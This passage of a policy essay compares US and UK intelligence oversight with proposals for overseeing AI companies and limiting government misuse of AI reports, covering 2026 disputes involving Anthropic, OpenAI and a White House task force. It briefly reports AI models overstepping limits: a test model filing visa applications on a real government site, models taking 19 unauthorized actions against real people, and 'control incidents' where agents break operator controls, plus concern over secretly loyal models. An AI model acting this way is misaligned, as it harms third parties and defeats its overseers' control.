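The president must normally report a finding before the operation starts. The committees can then ask for any document about the operation, including its legal justification. Agencies have some room to refuse, because the law requires "due regard" for protecting secret sources and methods.

A president who limits notice to the Gang of Eight has to give written reasons. After 180 days, the president must either let every committee member see the finding or give the eight leaders fresh reasons for waiting. The law doesn't limit how many times a president can extend the delay. Since 2010 the other members have at least had a right to know that a restricted finding exists and to receive a general description of it. A president who gives no advance notice to anyone must inform the full committees "in a timely fashion", which the law doesn't define.

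The committees can't veto a covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* says that Senator Howard Baker insisted on making this clear in 1980. The CIA usually pays for the start of an operation from a reserve fund that Congress refills every year, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money first. Members who object can complain to the president or try to cut off later funding. Once Congress has denied money for an activity, the agencies may not spend other funds on it.

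Members need staff to use these rights. Since 2004 each senator on the intelligence committee has had a designated staff member, but members of the House committee had no equivalent in 2018. Members of the Gang of Eight often can't share what they hear even with cleared staff.

### Who knew, and when

The committees' record since 2001 depends heavily on whether only a few leaders were told or everyone was. The table gives the dates for the three main cases, with the Iran arms sales for comparison.

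| Activity | Began | First members of Congress told | Full committees told | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sales to Iran | August 1985 | November 1986 | November 1986 | Lebanese magazine, November 1986 |
| Warrantless surveillance | October 2001 | Four committee leaders, October 2001 | May 2006 | New York Times, December 2005 |
| CIA interrogation program | 2002 | Committee leaders, September 2002 | September 2006 | Press reports, then President George W. Bush in September 2006 |
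| Search of Senate staff computers | January 2014 | Two committee leaders, January 2014 | By March 2014 | Press reports and a Senate speech, March 2014 |

#### Warrantless surveillance

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush had the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court approval that the 1978 act required. The few congressional leaders who knew could object only in private. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." He locked a copy of the letter in the committee's safe, and the program continued.

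The objection that changed the program came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify part of it as lawful. He and the director of the FBI prepared to resign, and Bush modified the program. The full committees got their briefings within about five months of the Times story. In 2008 Congress, with the support of most members who had been fully briefed, made much of the surveillance legal and gave the phone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

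Senator Ron Wyden faced a similar problem a few years later. He knew that the NSA was collecting millions of Americans' phone records but couldn't lawfully tell the public. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the agency collected any data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered no. Three months later, the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents revealing the program, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection.

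#### The CIA interrogation program

The CIA first waterboarded a prisoner in August 2002 and briefed the committees' leaders the following month. The leaders later disputed the agency's account of what it had told them. Nancy Pelosi said the CIA had not disclosed that it was already using waterboarding, while the agency's records indicated that it had. The leaders had no staff or notes of their own to settle the question. Jane Harman, who became the House committee's senior Democrat in 2003, wrote to the CIA that February urging it not to destroy its interrogation videos, but the agency destroyed them in 2005.

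Even the full Congress had limited power to stop the program. In 2008 it voted to restrict the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, but President Bush vetoed the bill. President Obama ended the program in January 2009.

The Senate committee's thorough investigation began only after that. Its staff read more than six million pages and wrote a report of about 6,700, and the committee published a summary in December 2014. The summary concluded that harsh methods had not been effective for getting information and that the CIA had repeatedly misled Congress and the White House. The CIA disputed much of the summary. The report is a very valuable historical record, but it came 12 years too late to protect any prisoner.

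Officials even disagreed about who in Congress should have been told. The Gang of Eight exception covers only covert actions. In 2009, Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, noted that Dennis Blair, the new director of national intelligence, had told the Senate that neither the surveillance program nor the interrogation program was a covert action. If so, the full committees should have been told about both from the start. But the former CIA director Michael Hayden had described the interrogation program as a covert action. The same problem of definition arises when an AI company decides whether it is using a model "extensively" enough to report it.

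#### The search of Senate computers

Committee staff did their research in a CIA building, on computers the CIA had supplied. In January 2014, CIA officers suspected that the staff had obtained an internal agency review, and searched the part of the network reserved for them. The CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, and its senior Republican about the search that month. A CIA lawyer then asked the Justice Department to investigate the staff.

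Feinstein described all this in a Senate speech in March, which was probably the strongest step available. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's files, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone, and a review board Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment.

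Overseers should not keep their notes on equipment that belongs to the organization they oversee. METR's staff at Anthropic use company equipment, so Anthropic could in principle see what they look at and which employees they talk to.

### Patrols and alarms

Congress does little regular inspection of most American agencies. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that this can be a sensible choice. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine samples of an agency's work to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and look closely only when someone does. The second kind takes legislators much less time and effort, and fear of a complaint may deter officials from misbehaving.

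Oversight by "fire alarm," in which outsiders alert Congress to problems, doesn't work well for secret activity. The political science site Good Authority points out that Congress can rely on think tanks and interest groups for information in other fields, but not in intelligence. Bawn notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the people who raise alarms are, by definition, those affected by a decision. But an investor on the losing side of a trade wouldn't know that an unreleased model had chosen the other side.

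People who do raise an alarm may also have their own motives. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews research in which a complainer with extreme views sounds the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. The paper's own analysis is about elections, and it finds that a challenger's alarms can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. A rival AI company would be well informed but would have an obvious motive to exaggerate, so officials would need their own experts to check its claims.

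That leaves patrols, which are the intelligence committees' job. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that they do it badly, drawing on more than eighty interviews and on counts of committee activity. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008, only two had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Most members of the House intelligence committee had served on it for four years or less. One staff member estimated that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material.

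Zegart blames incentives, since voters rarely care about intelligence, no district depends on it the way Iowa depends on farming, and members can't tell anyone what they have done. The intelligence committees also don't control the money; the appropriations committees do. In 2004 Rockefeller revealed that the Senate intelligence committee had voted twice to kill a secret satellite program, whose cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and that the appropriators had overruled it both times. One set of overseers undid the work of another, much as Gibson's argument would lead us to expect.

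Zegart thinks oversight would probably not improve much even if the executive branch told Congress everything at once, since "briefings are only as good as the questions asked in them". Simply collecting more reports from AI companies could likewise do little to improve oversight if officials don't ask good questions about them.

Counting hearings misses some of the committees' influence because, as Zegart accepts, officials sometimes drop an idea when they imagine explaining it to Congress. The Senate also abolished its eight-year limit on committee service in 2004, which should help. But the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* quotes an observer who describes "rather desultory police patrolling" interrupted by bursts of energy after a scandal or an intelligence failure, and counts five such bursts between the Church Committee and the errors about Iraq's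 weapons.

### Britain's committee

Parliament created the United Kingdom's Intelligence and Security Committee by law in 1994 and strengthened it in 2013. Its nine members come from both houses and include opposition politicians. They can serve for many years, which helps them build knowledge, and they choose their own chair. In 2020 they elected Julian Lewis over the government's preferred candidate, and the governing party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group the same day.

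The British committee has less power than the American ones in most other respects. The prime minister nominates its members, although Parliament has to approve them. The law generally lets it examine particular operations only after they end, and ministers can withhold information. It has no control over the agencies' budgets.

The reports of the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee go first to the prime minister, who can remove sensitive passages and effectively decides when the reports come out. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference, which wasn't published until July 2020, after a general election. In an earlier inquiry into the treatment of detainees after 2001, the government wouldn't let the committee interview the officers it had asked for, so the committee stopped the inquiry and, in 2018, published what it had.

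Britain's committee publishes substantial reports fairly regularly, and an AI committee should do the same. The delay in 2019 is a good reason not to let the head of government decide when reports are published. American committees have slightly more freedom here, at least formally. If the Senate committee votes to release classified information and the president objects, the full Senate can decide the matter, though it is not known to have overruled a president this way.

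### When the secret belongs to a company

Congress's strongest power over the CIA is control of its funding, but it has very little financial power over an AI company. Dillingham and colleagues note that in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Losing a $200 million contract would cost such a company about 2% of that amount.

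Companies can also resist oversight in ways the CIA can't, such as by funding a senator's opponent. Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI investors and executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Zegart argues that legislators neglect intelligence because they get no outside reward for paying attention to it. Members who supervise AI companies would get plenty of outside attention, some of it from donors who want less oversight.

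Members of an AI committee would have better incentives in one way, because they are among the most likely targets of political abuse. The senator in the earlier example, whose career an executive was trying to end with a hidden model, would have a strong reason to read the usage logs. But members might also look for material to use against companies that support their rivals.

Members might be able to say more in public than Wyden could, because much of what an AI company wants to hide is a trade secret rather than classified information. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and was not punished. But if members often revealed companies' designs, the companies would fight every request in court.

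The hardest problem is speed. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site suspected of helping sex traffickers. The chief executive refused to hand over documents, so in March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to sue, and in August a judge ordered the company to comply. The subcommittee published its findings in January 2017, and Backpage shut its adult section as they came out. This was a success by Senate standards, but it took 15 months. A president can keep a finding from the full committees for 180 days, which would also be far too long for AI. In the example from Stix and colleagues, an AI company makes a normal year's progress in six months.

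### A version for AI companies

A workable arrangement would send the same reports to an executive agency and to Congress at the same time, so neither could suppress them. Other bodies would get only what they needed. The table shows one version.

| Recipient | What it would receive | What it could do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | All reports, in full | Order tests, ask for logs, and suspend a model if Congress grants that power | The administration is allied with the company |
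| Joint committee of Congress | The same reports on the same day | Question executives, issue subpoenas, publish conclusions, write laws | Members lose interest, or one party blocks an inquiry |
| Technical office of Congress | Logs, test results and access to models | Check the reports and advise the committee | Congress stops paying for it |
| State attorneys general | Evidence of a likely violation in their state | Demand documents and sue | They lack experts, or federal law overrides theirs |

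#### Members from both parties

The closest precedent for the joint committee is the atomic energy committee that Congress set up in 1946. It had equal numbers of members from the House and the Senate, could send bills straight to a vote, and was widely considered one of the most powerful committees in Congress. The Congressional Research Service explains that the committee ended in 1977 partly because it had come to both shape atomic energy policy and oversee the agency that carried it out. An AI committee should therefore not also hand out AI subsidies or contracts, and its members shouldn't own shares in AI companies.

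A single joint committee would be quicker to inform and would keep trade secrets among fewer people. Critics of a joint intelligence committee argue that two committees check each other and that a small one sees less. For overseeing AI companies, speed probably matters more, especially since the Commerce Department and the states would provide other checks.

A committee with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would stop either party from using it against opponents, but it could also deadlock. The senior member from either party should therefore be able to see, without a vote, everything companies have already reported. This could be modeled on a 1928 law that lets any seven members of the main House oversight committee request information from an executive agency, although courts haven't settled whether members can sue when an agency refuses. A subpoena is more intrusive, so it could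 still require a majority, and therefore at least one vote from the other party.

#### A finding for companies

Written findings would transfer to AI companies better than budget control. Before anyone used an unreleased model without its normal safeguards, a named executive would sign a finding that stated the purpose, the people involved, an end date and any outside business that would pay or benefit. In an emergency, the executive could sign it up to 48 hours afterwards. Researchers often use such models for good reasons, and a large company would produce hundreds of findings a week if each use needed its own, so one finding would have to cover a whole project.

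An executive planning an abuse would either lie in the statement or not write one. Without a statement, the logs would contain unrestricted use that matched no approved project, which is much easier to search for than bad intentions. A false statement would itself be a crime, because federal law already provides up to five years in prison for lying in a document legally required to be submitted to Congress.

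#### Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

Most members of Congress would be no better able to evaluate a usage log than Rockefeller was to evaluate a description of the NSA's program. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had an agency for such problems, the Office of Technology Assessment. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. It had about 140 permanent staff, cost about $22 million a year by the end, and wrote some 750 reports.

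The Office of Technology Assessment sometimes contradicted the executive branch on secret subjects. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified information. Carter concluded that a near-perfect missile defense in space was too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office asked three outside experts to review it, and they supported Carter.

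Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting the legislature's own spending. It never repealed the law that created the office, so it could restart the office by funding it again. Asterisk considers this one of the more politically plausible ways to build AI expertise outside the executive branch, and notes that about three years ago a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced a bill to revive the office. The law also lets the office's governing board issue subpoenas by majority vote.

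Dillingham and colleagues want such an office to check whether the models that government agencies use are secretly loyal to anyone in the executive branch, since the executive's own testers have little reason to look for this. The office would report its results to Congress and, where possible, the public.

METR's first assessment at Anthropic can be used to roughly estimate the staff the office would need. About two and a half full-time people took eleven weeks, nearly a quarter, to answer one main question about one company. Asking one such question every quarter at five companies would take about 13 people. An office of the old size could handle several per company each quarter, even after setting aside staff for other work. Hiring them would be difficult because AI companies pay far more than Congress does. The office would also need its own secure computers, because Feinstein's staff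 discovered that the CIA could get into the ones it had provided for them.

Permanent staff would partly solve the problem of speed because they could read logs every week instead of waiting for a hearing. The law could require them to tell the senior member from each party about anything serious within three days. If a company asked to restrict a matter to those two members, the restriction should expire after 30 days, not 180.

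#### Subpoenas and the courts

A subpoena is of little use if Congress can't enforce it. It can refer a refusal to the Justice Department for prosecution, but the department may decline, particularly if the president is on the company's side. A 1978 law lets the Senate itself sue private parties to enforce subpoenas, as it did with Backpage, but the law doesn't cover the House or joint committees. Congress could extend the law to the new committee and require judges to rule within a few weeks.

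Congress itself couldn't sue to stop the abuse. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that commissioners appointed by congressional leaders may not enforce federal law, because enforcement belongs to the executive branch. The committee could uncover a crime and publish its conclusions, but a prosecutor would have to bring the case. The committee should consult prosecutors before granting immunity to a company executive, since courts overturned the convictions of Oliver North and John Poindexter because of the immunity Congress had given them.

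If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, whistleblowers would have their own route to court, and some warnings would still get through even if the committee's own monitoring was poor.

#### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can bring cases that a president would prefer to drop, because the president can't fire them. Voters elect them in 43 states. Most can demand documents before they sue, and New York's has an unusually strong law against securities fraud, which doesn't require proof that a trader meant to deceive anyone. They still couldn't bring a case against an executive who trades lawfully on a model's forecasts.

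State attorneys general should get evidence only when the committee or the Commerce Department finds a likely violation in their state. Sending every compute report to 50 offices would make leaks more likely, and most offices couldn't interpret the reports. Asterisk proposes a federally funded network of technical experts for state attorneys general, regulators and courts, based at the Federal Trade Commission. It acknowledges that this would probably need a Democratic president and a Democratic majority in at least one chamber. Basing the network at the commission is also riskier now that the president can dismiss its commissioners at will. A technical office that answered to both parties in Congress could lend its experts to the states instead.

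State attorneys general have political motives too, and some will be running for governor. They also depend on state laws, but even if the FRONTIER Act displaced the states' reporting rules, attorneys general could still enforce state fraud and consumer protection laws, which are the most likely to cover an insider who lies about how the company uses its best model.

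## Limiting what the government can do with what it learns

Officials who read reports on unreleased models learn things that only company insiders used to know, and could misuse that information in much the same ways. They can also award government contracts, block exports and prosecute, which company executives cannot do. The 2026 disputes between the Trump administration and AI companies give some idea of which limits on officials would work.

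### How officials could abuse what they see

Officials could use a model before almost anyone else has it, for example during the early access that the June 2026 order invites companies to give. Guariglia (2026), of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a House subcommittee that this is awkward when the model is good at hacking, because the government protects American computers but also breaks into other people's. An agency that finds a flaw in common software can report it for repair or keep it for spying.

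The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for years and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Someone stole the tool and published it in April 2017, and a month later hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Guariglia expects AI to make keeping flaws secret even riskier because more people will find the same ones. Suppose an agency holds 20 flaws, and outsiders have a 5% chance of finding each one within a year. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If AI raises the chance for each flaw to 20%, the chance that they find at least one rises to 99%.

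Officials could also use what they know to pressure companies. A compute report can reveal that a company is about to launch a model, which is when a delay would hurt most. An honest incident report describes what failed and what the engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such a report could help a prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Dillingham and colleagues list ways the government can apply pressure, including contracts, chip export licenses and antitrust cases. They add that officials may not have to threaten anyone, because companies in heavily regulated industries learn to guess what regulators want.

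In the worst case, an official and an executive work together. The executive lets the official's party plan its campaign with an unreleased model, and the official gets an antitrust case dropped. Reports on the model then go to an official who already knows about the abuse and wants to hide it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a milder version, in which an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election and leave out the Democrats.

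### Why a single project would be worse

Some people want the government to combine the leading AI work into one project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI with general, human-level abilities. One project would be easier to guard against spies than five companies, and it could slow down for safety without an American rival overtaking it.

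Concentrating chips in one project would also make every abuse described above easier. Today, an agency with early access to a model loses its advantage when the company releases the model or a competitor catches up, usually within months. If one project had most of the chips, no domestic competitor could catch up. Officials wouldn't need to pressure an executive who already worked for them. The same person might be both official and executive, and so wouldn't need anyone else to conspire with. Staff who objected would have nowhere else to do the same work, and outsiders could no longer judge a hidden model by comparing it with other companies' public ones.

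The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and for most of the war only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an investigation of wartime spending, agreed not to look into the project's plants at the secretary of war's request. He got a full briefing on the bomb only in April 1945, 13 days after becoming president.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

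Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then fell out because Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

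On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation restricted the use of Claude by the military, and by defense contractors in their Pentagon work. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court, as the technology industry group CCIA explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

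Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for the company on all but one of its claims, finding that the designation under the first law was unconstitutional retaliation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its "arrogance" in criticizing officials.

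Challenges under the second law, passed in 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority wrote that judges owe the Pentagon more deference on national security. It concluded that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The 2018 law covers people who "manipulate" a system, and the majority decided that this didn't require bad intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive sabotage, not an honest contractor enforcing its terms.

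The Pentagon reasonably worries about depending on a company that might switch off or change a model. In June the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company could do so without approval, according to the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An army also has good reason to avoid weapons that their manufacturer controls. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI, Google and other companies to use their technology on classified networks, NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026) reported.

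Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering seeking further review. Lin's ruling was still in effect, so one designation was unlawful and the other was valid.

The dispute was about contract terms for existing products, so it is not evidence that officials misuse reports on unreleased models. But it shows how far officials may go against a company whose conditions they dislike, and detailed reports on that company would have given them more information to use against it.

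### An order that cut off every customer

Export controls gave the government much more power over Anthropic than a $200 million contract did. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid compliance problems.

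The government cited national security and a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. After meeting AI executives at the G7 summit in France that month, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the company and the White House began working on a way to rate such flaws. Anthropic has since sold newer versions of Fable to the public.

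Before previewing GPT-5.6 on 26 June, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities. The officials asked it to start with a small group of partners, and it agreed and told them who the partners were. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress thinks these steps amount to one. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call the export power a "kill switch" and argue that no new AI law will matter much while officials can use that power without limits.

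Lutnick's order restricted models that already had outside customers, so officials didn't need reports on unreleased ones to issue it. But it also changed who could use a model inside the company, a power an overseer would need to stop a rogue executive. Officials used that power against employees because of their nationality, without a published standard. OpenAI's case is better evidence about visibility, because officials saw an unreleased model and then influenced who got it. Their request may well have been wise, but outsiders can't tell, because the government hasn't published its reasons.

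### The unpublished review framework

On 4 August, the White House presented its framework for reviewing new models to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a source told Nolan that neither term was clearly defined. It seems to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

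Companies reportedly submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, officials keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit access by the company's own employees. The restriction on employees may be the first federal limit on internal use, although it is voluntary and short. Staff could have been using earlier checkpoints for months before the review starts.

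*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the briefings. The companies that were briefed make most of the models the framework covers, so this doesn't prove favoritism. But they learned the rules before their smaller competitors did, and the public can't check how officials choose the trusted partners.

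### The Super Intelligence Force

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Executives signed a voluntary accord, which Trump has called "morally binding". Five days later, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

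Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority.

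The Super Intelligence Force got information quickly. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The company had itself reported the incident to the government. The Force responded by telling AI developers to disclose such incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate delays. Stan (2026) wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force adopted a charter on 15 October and assigned Michael to build a reporting system. The Force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

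The next day, three agencies published voluntary practices for handling "control incidents". Hoefer explains that these are cases in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and breaks through its operator's controls. This definition wouldn't cover an executive who abuses a model by telling it to plan trades or a campaign, because the model would be following instructions.

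The Force has shown that a White House can get companies to report without a new law, at least when they fear what might happen if they don't. But those reports will go into a system that Michael is building, and his department blacklisted Anthropic. Ferguson's agency has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that has had a near-miss might well decide not to report it, though there is no public evidence that the Force has misused a report.

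The Force could also bring officials and executives too close together. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six leading developers joined the accord, and that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Such a body could draw on a lot of expertise, but it would give the largest companies a say over rules for smaller ones.

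### Testers who answer to the president

Dillingham and colleagues argue that the executive branch can't be trusted to look for every kind of secret loyalty. Testers at the Commerce Department, the NSA and the Pentagon have reason to look for a model trained to favor the company that built it, because that loyalty threatens the government they work for, but if the model favors the president, it serves their own boss. The president's officials also control contracts and licenses that could persuade a company to plant such a loyalty.

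Earlier administrations have also pressured technology companies. Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's efforts to get social media platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court found that the White House had unconstitutionally coerced the platforms. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was legal.

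The conflict-of-interest argument wrongly assumes that the executive branch acts as one person. Career testers and rival agencies might discover a model's hidden loyalty to one president, and the next administration would be eager to expose it, so planting a long-lasting loyalty is risky. But a tester who found one would have to report it to a superior, and if its purpose was to keep the president in power, there might be no next administration to find it.

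The separation between testers and the White House has already weakened. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that the center's officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Nobody has shown that this changed a test result.

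### Which safeguards would have worked

#### Separate testers and limited purposes

One safeguard is to separate the people who test a model from the agencies that would use it. The NSA doesn't meet this standard, because its director decides which models the June order covers and its staff hack foreign computers. CAISI comes closer because it has no intelligence or military role, but the informal arrangement with the White House weakens that separation. Congress could write CAISI's independence into law. This separation would not have helped Anthropic in March, when the Pentagon was acting as a customer.

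A law could also forbid officials to use the reports to award contracts, trade shares or help a campaign. Federal law already protects census answers in a similar way, but Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in Washington, D.C.

Limits on why the government can use information are also hard to enforce, because an official can always give another reason. Lin had unusually good evidence of the government's motives because Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of arrogance, but a more careful official would leave less evidence. Still, such a limit would help with the Force's reporting system, where a company might want a guarantee that the Pentagon won't use an honest report against it in contract talks. Like the pilots' reporting rule, the limit would need an exception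 for crimes.

#### Published rules, courts and deadlines

The EU publishes the legal basis for its access to models. RUSI contrasts America's classified threshold with Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which let regulators request documents and evaluate models. Some secrecy may be justified, because if a company knew exactly how good at hacking a model had to be before the rules covered it, it could aim just below that level. But officials could keep the tests secret and still publish who decides, how long they have and who the trusted partners are. RUSI thinks a shared standard would also help companies resist pressure, because each one now negotiates alone.

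Courts protected Anthropic in only one of its two cases. Lin's injunction took 23 days, and the Washington ruling against the company took 206. Courts have even less power over export controls, because Congress exempted most decisions under its 2018 export control law from the ordinary rules that let companies challenge agencies in court. They had no role in the delay of GPT-5.6 because OpenAI agreed to it, and few companies will sue a government that can block their next product.

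Deadlines work without anyone suing. If an order like Lutnick's lapsed after a few weeks, officials would have to justify it again to keep it in force. Beier and MacCarthy suggest that safety audits should similarly count as approved after a fixed time, as mergers do in American antitrust review. But an understaffed agency could miss the date and let a dangerous model through. A deadline also wouldn't have helped OpenAI, which was never under an order.

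#### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress approve the government's most dangerous AI systems one at a time, roughly as the Senate approves cabinet secretaries. O'Keefe's reasoning is that one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department, so its design could matter as much as the choice of who runs the department. The process would have four steps:

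1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States, and bans AI from them by default.
2. Agencies develop and test a system, with enough funding that vendors will accept the risk of rejection.
3. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal covering the system, its test results, its safeguards, who may use it and what changes are allowed.
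4. Congress negotiates and then passes an ordinary law that approves only that system, perhaps with an expiry date.

Simple, narrow AI tools and testing would have standing approval. Officials who willfully broke the ban and companies that willfully helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe's example is a system that combines data the government has bought, security camera footage and information people have already given it, such as mortgage applications. Such a system would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A government could also use it to search for crimes by its opponents while ignoring those of its friends, and a defendant would struggle to prove that this had happened.

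This proposal would have settled half of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Mass surveillance of Americans would probably need a vote, so the country's rule on it wouldn't depend on one company's contract. Autonomous weapons used abroad aren't among O'Keefe's examples. The proposal wouldn't have affected the export order, because it covers how the government uses AI, not how it treats AI companies.

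O'Keefe expects the objection that a gridlocked Congress would leave the government unable to use AI well. O'Keefe replies that automating the executive branch without more oversight would be disastrous, and that early Congresses decided details as small as soldiers' rations. But a Congress controlled by the president's party might approve everything, and an agency could call a system a test and keep it running for years. The penalties are modeled on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't provided. That law has carried criminal penalties for more than a century, and nobody is known to have been prosecuted under it.

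#### More recipients, including allies

The Force reports only to the White House. Sending the same reports to a joint committee of Congress would let the opposition party see whether officials were treating one company worse than another. The committee would also have been a simple way to check the review framework, since legislators can read classified rules even if the public can't.

Observers from allied countries would be harder for a president to control. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests American models, and in August 2026 it disclosed that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests, according to Nolan. British testers also have no career reason to ignore a model's loyalty to an American president.

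But the president can probably shut out allied observers. Read literally, Lutnick's order would have cut off British testers along with every other foreigner, so observers would need a right of access in a treaty or an American law. Allies also have their own interests. Britain relies on American intelligence, so it might keep an embarrassing finding private. RUSI notes that British companies are planning their own frontier model, which gives American companies a reason to object to sharing trade secrets with the British government.

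### Independent commissions after the 2026 ruling

Congress has often handed sensitive work to commissions that the president couldn't easily control. The Federal Trade Commission has five seats, with staggered seven-year terms and no more than three members from one party. By law, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners anyway. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and in June 2026 the Court ruled for the president.

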